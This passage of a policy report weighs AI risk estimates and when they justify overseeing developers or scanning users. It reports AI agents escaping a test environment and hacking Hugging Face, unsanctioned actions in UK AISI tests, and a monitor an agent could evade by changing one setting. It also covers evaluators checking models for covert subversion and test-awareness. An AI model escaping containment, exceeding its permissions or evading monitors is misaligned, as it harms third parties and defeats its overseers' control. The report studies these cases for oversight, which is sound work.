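| The scenario | Published classifications of attackers, targets and methods | Four experts helped to choose and refine it |
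| Losses without AI | Threat reports, police data, case studies | The modellers filled gaps; one expert reviewed the values |
| The AI's ability | The hardest task it solves on a benchmark | The modellers chose which benchmark stands for which step |
| The effect of that ability on each factor | Nine cybersecurity experts | Almost entirely judgment |
| The total | A computer simulation | The choice of curves and of which steps are necessary |

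The model's only direct measurements of AI come from the two benchmarks, or standard test sets: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Everything the model uses to convert a solved puzzle into dollars comes from the nine experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and only these nine accepted.

Each expert gave 50 sets of answers, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and answered again.

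For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers. Its average is:

(lowest possible value + 4 × best guess + highest possible value) ÷ 6

If an expert's best guess is 100 groups and the fitted curve runs from 80 to 300, the curve's average is 130. A high upper limit therefore raises the estimate even if the expert thinks a value that high is unlikely. The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

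Some invented figures show how the multiplication works. Without AI, suppose that 100 groups make 20 attempts each, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000:

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million

If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 25, the success rate to 9% and the damage to $220,000, the yearly loss is:

120 × 25 × 0.09 × $220,000 = $59 million

Four moderate changes have tripled the loss, and errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors is 50% too high, the estimated loss is about five times the true value.

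The experts disagreed most about the quantities, and their disagreement grew as the AI became more capable. For one factor, an expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. For the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total loss expected by the human experts could be more than ten times that expected by the simulated ones.

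The findings that AI as of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of nine scenarios, and raised it most for simple phishing, come from the simulated experts. For phishing, Murray and colleagues had no benchmark that measured AI's ability to deceive people, so they inferred it from hacking tests. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, which may partly be because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

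Murray and colleagues advise against using their model's exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so the model leaves out the effect of a developer's safeguards. The model meets some of the standards drawn from the earlier cases better than most AI risk numbers do, because it separates the baseline from the added risk, gives a range, and lets critics see which factor they dispute. It has not met the standard of being tested on new data. Researchers could test parts of it by comparing its forecasts with later counts of ransomware attacks, though they would have to allow for attacks that victims don't disclose.

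### Incidents in tests and in use

Counts of real mishaps would replace some of this guesswork. Two public collections exist, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ziosi and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and that the collections are hard to use together. The number of reports therefore depends on who chooses to report and on what journalists find interesting.

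It also lacks a denominator. Suppose reports double from 100 to 200 in a year. If AI use tripled in that time, the reported rate per use fell by a third. If the share of incidents reported rose from 10% to 20%, the true number of incidents did not change. An official could honestly present the same 200 reports as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, that it is becoming safer, or that reporting has improved.

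Tests at least have a known number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, though with so few runs the true rate in the same test could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs, which gives 16%, would overstate how often a run went wrong, because some runs contained several actions.

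The Institute carried out these runs with the safeguards off, so the result describes what the model may do without them, which engineers need to know when designing safeguards. To estimate how often the same thing would happen to a customer, which this result does not do, the Institute would have to repeat the test with safeguards on and choose tasks that resemble ordinary use. A single confirmed incident is still enough to show that a failure is possible and to justify looking for its cause, as the failure of the German reactor's shutdown system did.

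### Probabilities of extinction

The most quoted AI risk numbers are experts' probabilities that AI will wipe out humanity. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and world events. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were:

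| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify one. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to use a theory, as an astronomer does when extending a known relationship between size and frequency to estimate the danger from large asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will be developed and controlled. That leaves personal judgment, which has produced estimates that differ more than a hundredfold.

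Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt that a track record shows whose judgment to trust on AI risk. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never reports less than 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

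That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and because 99% of the questions involve probabilities that the second forecaster estimates correctly. A test confined to rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, she should expect three to happen, and if she were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Her error is therefore detectable in principle, but the test needs hundreds of unlikely events that resolve within a few years, and passing it would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

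Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible underestimates because, they argue, those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. The board that reviewed the NSA's telephone program also split over who bears the burden of proof.

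Defenders of such forecasts answer that a person who avoids numbers and calls the risk "negligible" has still made an estimate, but one that others can interpret as they like. Changes in a forecast over time can also be informative. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the combined forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34% to 70%, while commentators were still contradicting each other. The comparison with AI risk is limited, because everyone could see within weeks whether the invasion forecast was right.

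Their best argument is that examining the reasons behind risk estimates can show which evidence would narrow a disagreement. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. Asked about a large AI-enabled attack on the power grid in the next five years, the sceptic says 1% and the colleague 80%. The sceptic adds that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 0.5%. Nobody can check their estimates of catastrophe, but in five years everyone will be able to check whether the attack happened, and the two now know that it would bring their estimates closer together.

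Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised further objections. One argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another thought the probabilities even less useful than Narayanan and Kapoor did, because policy needs to know how far a measure would reduce the risk. The danger from asteroids can be estimated for the case where people do nothing, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Its danger exists only because people build it, and building it includes making it do what its users want.

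Much of this dispute comes from treating "unreliable" and "uninformative" as the same. The extinction estimates are unreliable because equally serious people give very different answers and nobody can check them. They can still be informative, depending on the decision. Suppose an inexpensive safety measure is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support it, although their estimates differ eightfold. If the measure were so expensive that it made sense only above 1%, they would disagree, and the estimates would not be enough to decide whether to adopt it.

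Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This is sound advice for most measures, but one of their readers seems right to add that a policy should also make sense if the risk is high. The tournament's figures can support putting the question on a government's agenda and funding research. They are far too weak a basis for deciding how severely to restrict a particular company, and they provide no information about any particular user.

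### What developers leave unquantified

AI developers mostly base their own decisions on capability thresholds. In a safety framework, a company says which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards it would add if a model developed them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

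The scorers worked at SaferAI, which promotes this kind of risk management, so the low scores partly reflect the demanding standard they support. They also scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. But they estimate that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54%, so the difficulty of the test does not fully explain the low scores.

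The largest gap for this report is the lack of a defined level of acceptable risk, on which every company scored below 25%. The frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could measure. By contrast, under a US aviation rule cited by Koessler and colleagues, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

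Without such a figure, nobody can say whether a safeguard is good enough. A company may report that its model crossed a threshold and that it then added filters, but not how likely serious misuse was before the filters, how much they reduced that likelihood, or what chance remains. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out a safety margin, which should allow for abilities that the tests missed and for safeguards that fail.

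The frameworks also tend to treat each danger separately. If a company accepted a 1% chance of disaster from each of five unrelated causes, it would be accepting a 4.9% chance of at least one, even if its framework never stated the total. Adding up the dangers is harder when they involve different kinds of harm, such as financial losses, violations of rights and deaths.

Developers have some reason to be cautious about publishing probabilities. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, as bank capital rules did before supervisors began checking banks' models against daily losses. AI developers have no comparable daily record of losses against which to check their estimates. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state what level of risk they would accept, use it to help choose capability thresholds,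 and rely mainly on those thresholds.

The ransomware model shows how uncertain even that would be. Suppose a regulator would tolerate a doubling of expected losses and wanted to set a benchmark score as the limit. Two groups of estimators might disagree tenfold about AI at a given score, with one expecting it to add 50% to losses and the other 500%. The regulator would allow the AI under the first estimate but not the second. It could still set a limit, but would have to explain whose judgment it had followed and when it would check the result.

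## When AI risk measurements could justify monitoring

A government can monitor the companies that develop AI, much as it inspects nuclear reactors, or the people who use it, which is more like giving a polygraph test to a whole workforce. Evidence that would justify monitoring developers may be far too weak to justify monitoring users.

### What triggers oversight of developers now

Most legal duties begin when a developer reaches a certain size:

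| Source | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; larger companies also publish a safety framework |
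| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar limits on training and revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Being a "large frontier developer" | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company's signature | Monitor models; work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

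Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first US law to regulate frontier developers, which train the most capable models. None of the triggers in the table is an estimate of risk. That is acceptable for a reporting duty, because reporting costs a large company little and does not imply wrongdoing.

Audits and inspections are more demanding for a company, and the rules for them are vaguer. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires independent outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes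 outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the companies. Illinois has a firmer requirement, but its yearly audit covers compliance with the law, and a company could comply fully with safeguards that are too weak.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission examine a model directly if it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. Of these rules, this one comes closest to an inspection triggered by evidence.

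The White House accord is voluntary. NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and that it signalled no government regulation for now. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, claims that the administration also uses an undisclosed framework to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. If he is right, outsiders cannot check this threshold for federal intervention, just as Dutch welfare claimants could not check SyRI.

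### California's lawsuit and the count of 80

A court may soon decide how closely to supervise OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

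Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Like the NSA's count of 54, this count combines a serious case with others that may have been minor, and it lacks a denominator, as other counts of AI incidents do. If prosecutors treat a long list of incidents as proof of recklessness, other developers will have a reason to record fewer. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, 80 violations would bring $400,000 in fines. That would hardly deter OpenAI, so the court's power to order changes matters much more.

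### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI developer. The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would do some of the embedded work itself.

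*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The system watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing one setting let an agent avoid it entirely. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not run the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

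The March trial is good evidence that insiders can use their access to find faults that outside tests would miss. Neither trial could show how many faults remained.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, set out seven questions that any such arrangement must answer. Their recommendations go well beyond what OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November 2026, when it also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms for Apollo:

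| Question | GovAI recommendation | Apollo's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| What can they see? | The same as employees who do similar work | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and some researchers |
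| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months |
| When do they act? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | In two planned stages |
| On what terms? | Access, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | OpenAI must attest to findings from staff conversations unless Apollo can establish them independently |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Two reports, in which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

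After a serious finding, Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to answer for the company's response, the board to hear of unresolved concerns, and a government body to step in if the board fails. Gabriel Alfour of Torchbearer Community, an advocacy group, argues that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. METR's discovery of the monitoring gap suggests he overstates this, since a company may want to fix a fault once it knows about it. He is right about findings that would be expensive to act on, such as one that would mean abandoning a model.

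Apollo will organize its work around four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are better than a general promise of access because readers can ask what evidence would disprove each one.

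The claims also depend on one another. If monitors notice half of all attempts at subversion, they would miss a single attempt half the time. Finding no attempts is therefore weak evidence that none occurred unless Apollo can first show that attempts would be visible. Watching a model during training helps here too. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed that rise.

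Critics say the access falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

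The staff restrictions are probably the most serious of these limits. At Davis-Besse, an employee who understood the leakage and the rust could have explained them to the NRC's inspectors. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly meets OpenAI's duties under the White House accord but not Altman's promise. He still welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

The four organizations also have different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work may make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to oversight.

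Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A favourable report from Accenture will convince fewer people, even if its work is honest. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

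Evaluators with full access also need sound tests, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, says that nobody has settled what a good evaluation is, and that an evaluator must now examine everything an agent did to reach its answer, in case it took a shortcut. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Embedded evaluators can therefore find faults in a company that wants to find them, but they offer much less protection against one that hides things. IAEA inspectors face a similar limit with undeclared activity.

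### The break-even probability

Whether a more expensive measure is worth adopting depends on how likely the harm is. Let p be the probability of the harm without the measure, H its cost, r the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and C the cost of the measure over the same period. The expected benefit is p × r × H. The measure pays for itself if this exceeds C, so the break-even probability is:

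p* = C ÷ (r × H)

Suppose oversight of developers costs $1 billion, removes 10% of the risk of a disaster and the disaster would cost $1 trillion:

p* = $1 billion ÷ (0.10 × $1 trillion) = 1%

Serious people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster range from 0.01% to 10%, on both sides of the 1% at which monitoring would break even. The expected benefit is $10 million, a hundredth of the cost, if the probability is 0.01%, and $10 billion, ten times the cost, if it is 10%. These estimates therefore do not settle whether monitoring is worth its cost.

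The share of the risk that oversight removes, r, is as uncertain as the probability of a disaster, p, and gets less attention. The break-even probability would be 10% if the oversight removed only 1% of the risk, and about 0.3% if it removed 30%, so an estimate of p alone can't show whether the oversight is justified. Nobody has measured how much any of the current rules reduces the chance of a disaster.

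The result can also depend too heavily on H. If somebody values the disaster at $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability falls a thousandfold, and almost any intrusion looks worthwhile. The formula also weighs a dollar spent by a company and a dollar's worth of lost privacy equally. It is a reasonable first check on rules for developers, but a poor way to decide whom to search.

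Cheap measures can be justified despite much more disagreement about the risk. A reporting duty that cost $10 million would break even at a risk of 0.1% if it removed only 1% of that risk, and at 0.01%, the bottom of the range, if it removed 10%.

### Oversight that gathers information

Some oversight is valuable mainly because it would reveal whether stronger measures make sense. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the probability of the disaster is 10%, and a 95% chance that it is 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, below the break-even point, so the regulator would not adopt the $1 billion measure. But suppose an inspection could reveal which figure is right. In the bad case, the measure would be worth $10 billion − $1 billion, or $9 billion. The inspection is then worth up to:

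0.05 × $9 billion = $450 million

Even an inspection that detected the bad case only half the time, with no false alarms, would be worth $225 million. Evidence too weak to justify the restriction can therefore still justify an inspection. Bommasani and colleagues recommended several kinds of "evidence-generating policy" to California on similar grounds, including harmful-incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

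The argument has two limits. An inspection is worth nothing if the regulator has no power to act on the result or would do the same thing whatever inspectors found. The regulator can also use any result to justify closer inspection indefinitely, since it can say that finding a problem means it needs to look harder and that finding nothing means the problem must be well hidden.

The remedy is for the agency to decide beforehand what results would lead it to reduce oversight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden fault, and each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding it. The chance of a fault falls to about 11% after one clean inspection and to about 1.5% after four. The agency could announce that it will return to lighter checks after four clean inspections. If no number of clean inspections would lead it to do so, it isn't using them as evidence.

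AI makes this harder because the systems being inspected keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for the same reason. A developer that often releases new models could then face close supervision indefinitely. That seems tolerable for a handful of very large companies, as it does for banks and reactors, provided the legislature has to renew the program and can see its findings. It would be much harder to justify for private individuals, because inspecting them would mean reading their conversations, which is itself intrusive.

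Some checks reveal very little beyond the fact being checked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be working on an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. If 1% of the chips were working on a secret run, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. The method covers only data centres that the auditor knows about, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

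### Scanning 1.2 billion users

Now suppose that a company scans the conversations of 1.2 billion users for people who are planning mass violence. One user in a million is dangerous, or 1,200 in all. The scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be an excellent result. A second, independent review then examines everyone the scan flagged, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

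| Stage | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1,080 | About 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| Second review | 972 | About 12,000 | 7.5% |

The second review makes a flag about 80 times more likely to be right. It also misses 108 dangerous people the scan had caught, which brings the total missed to 228. If each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 people.

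It is generous to assume that the two reviews err independently, because both are based on the same words. A novelist's detailed murder plot that the software flags may also alarm a human reviewer. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless cases instead of 1%, about 120,000 harmless users would remain flagged and the predictive value would fall to 0.8%. Repeating the scan increases the number of people wrongly flagged, to about 14 million in a year if it runs every month and its errors are independent from one month to the next.

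The base rate is a guess, and if it were one dangerous user in 100,000, 45% of the flags would be correct after the second review. To test the claimed sensitivity, the company would need a large sample of real conversations from people who later carried out attacks, and few exist. Dangerous users who know about the scan can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, which harmless users have no reason to do.

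A 7.5% chance of finding a mass murderer may be enough to justify a phone call, since police follow up many tips that are less reliable. But they would also be contacting 12,000 harmless people because of something they typed to a chatbot. A model that refuses dangerous requests from everybody would be a less intrusive way to prevent some of the same harm, because nobody would have to decide who is dangerous.

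### EU scanning of private messages

The EU has argued about a real program of this kind for years. A temporary 2021 law let messaging companies search for child sexual abuse material despite EU privacy rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order such searches for known images, new images and attempts by adults to groom children.

The Commission's impact assessment relied on accuracy figures from the suppliers. Thorn, an American nonprofit that makes detection software, claimed that its image classifier at one setting found 80% of the abuse images in a test set and that 99.9% of its flags were correct. Microsoft claimed 88% accuracy for a tool that detects grooming, meaning that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged.

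Both figures are positive predictive values, so they depend on how common abuse was in the data. If half of Thorn's test images showed abuse, a predictive value of 99.9% would imply a false positive rate of about 0.08%. If only 1 in 10,000 images in private messages showed abuse, about 9% of the images flagged by the same classifier at the same setting would show abuse.

In its 2023 report on how the temporary law had worked, the Commission said the available data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the law was proportionate, but that there were no indications it was disproportionate. The absence of such indications is little reassurance, since poor data would hide them too. The German federal police have reported that nearly half of the about 206,000 suspected cases passed to them in 2024 involved nothing criminal under German law.

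A predictive value of roughly one half is still far better than 9%. One likely reason is that much of the scanning checks files against a list of known abuse images, which produces very few errors. Supporters of scanning can also point to children whom police have found through such reports. Their case is strong for known images but weaker for software that judges new images or the meaning of a conversation. Scanning AI conversations for dangerous plans would require software that judges meaning.

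### When AI companies call the police

AI companies already pass some users' conversations to the authorities. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its systems send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. American companies must also report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in the same period of 2024. The company had more users and more ways to upload images, so this increase doesn't show how much abuse grew.

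In the best-known case, OpenAI closed the account of a user in British Columbia over violent content in June 2025 but did not call the police. Staff discussed a referral but decided that the account showed no credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported the earlier decision, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral criteria and would refer the same account under the new ones.

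Loosening them may have been right. A human reviewer had already looked at this account, so the relevant base rate was the rate of attacks among users banned for violent messages, which is presumably much higher than one in a million. But one missed attacker cannot show where the threshold should be. Outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had closed, how many of those users later hurt someone, and what happened to the harmless people it referred to the police. If 10,000 users had written comparable things and one had attacked, a rule that referred the attacker would also have referred the other 9,999.

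### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most ambitious argument for monitoring everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from common materials. A small share of people would want to destroy a city, and if all of them could, few cities would survive.

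Bostrom argues that such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing, and he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software and officials monitor. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He also warns that surveillance on this scale, or even just building the capacity for it, could help a tyrant.

This conditional argument is hard to dismiss. If one angry person could kill a million people with a weekend's work, most people would give up a lot of privacy to stop him. But the argument includes no estimate of how likely that is, so it cannot by itself show that a government should build the system now.

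It also requires surveillance to be far more reliable than the best scans. Suppose ten people can each cause a catastrophe, and the two-stage review above catches each with an independent probability of 81%. The chance of catching all ten is about 12%. Raising that chance to 90% would require catching each person about 99% of the time. Bostrom can answer that constant video would give officers many opportunities to notice a plan, and that stopping nine catastrophes out of ten is still very valuable. Both answers are reasonable, but officers would have less to notice if a person needed less to cause a catastrophe.

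At present, only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a government can require safeguards at those companies, which is less intrusive than watching billions of people. That advantage would shrink if models with catastrophic abilities became free to download. Bostrom's argument would then be stronger, but large AI companies would not reach the people he has in mind by scanning their own users.

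### Conditions for each level of intrusion

For AI, matching the evidence to the intrusion would mean roughly the following:

| Measure | Evidence needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | A plausible route to serious harm | Clear definitions; regular review of the compute threshold |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | A dangerous capability in tests, or a serious incident | Independent funding; free access to staff; a right to publish; a duty to respond |
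| Unannounced inspections | Conflicting records or signs of concealment | Limits on what inspectors may take; a result that ends the inspections |
| Orders to pause or withdraw a model | Findings about that model, and a benefit that exceeds the cost across a realistic range of estimates | A prompt appeal; an expiry date |
| Human review of users' flagged conversations | A false positive rate measured on real conversations | Published error rates; no penalty based on the score alone |
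| Referral of a user to the police | A specific and credible threat, confirmed by a person | Records of outcomes; an outside check on the threshold |
| General surveillance of users | Proof that a few people could cause a catastrophe, that scanning would stop nearly all of them, and that nothing milder would | No present program could meet these |

People dispute these conditions from both sides. The signatories of the White House accord chose voluntary commitments, while Illinois has made a yearly audit compulsory. Von Arx would give evaluators much more access than OpenAI has allowed. Belfield would make data-centre checks routine, without waiting for signs of concealment. He has a good reason, since random checks work best when they don't depend on suspicion. But they suit chips better than offices, where a surprise visit exposes staff and trade secrets.

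People disagree most about orders to pause a model. Narayanan and Kapoor would not base such orders on extinction probabilities, and the condition in the table is consistent with their view because it requires findings about the particular model. Those who think a disaster is likely reply that clear findings may come too late. A short pause with a fixed end date partly answers that objection, since it costs a developer only weeks of revenue and can end as soon as the tests are complete.

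Tumbler Ridge has strengthened the demand for earlier referrals of users to the police, and relatives of the victims can reasonably ask why a threat had to be imminent as well as credible. Privacy advocates answer that people confide their worst thoughts to chatbots, and that some will stop seeking help if they expect a visit from the police, though nobody has measured how many. An AI company could learn part of the answer by asking an independent body to follow up a random sample of the cases it referred and the cases it decided not to refer.
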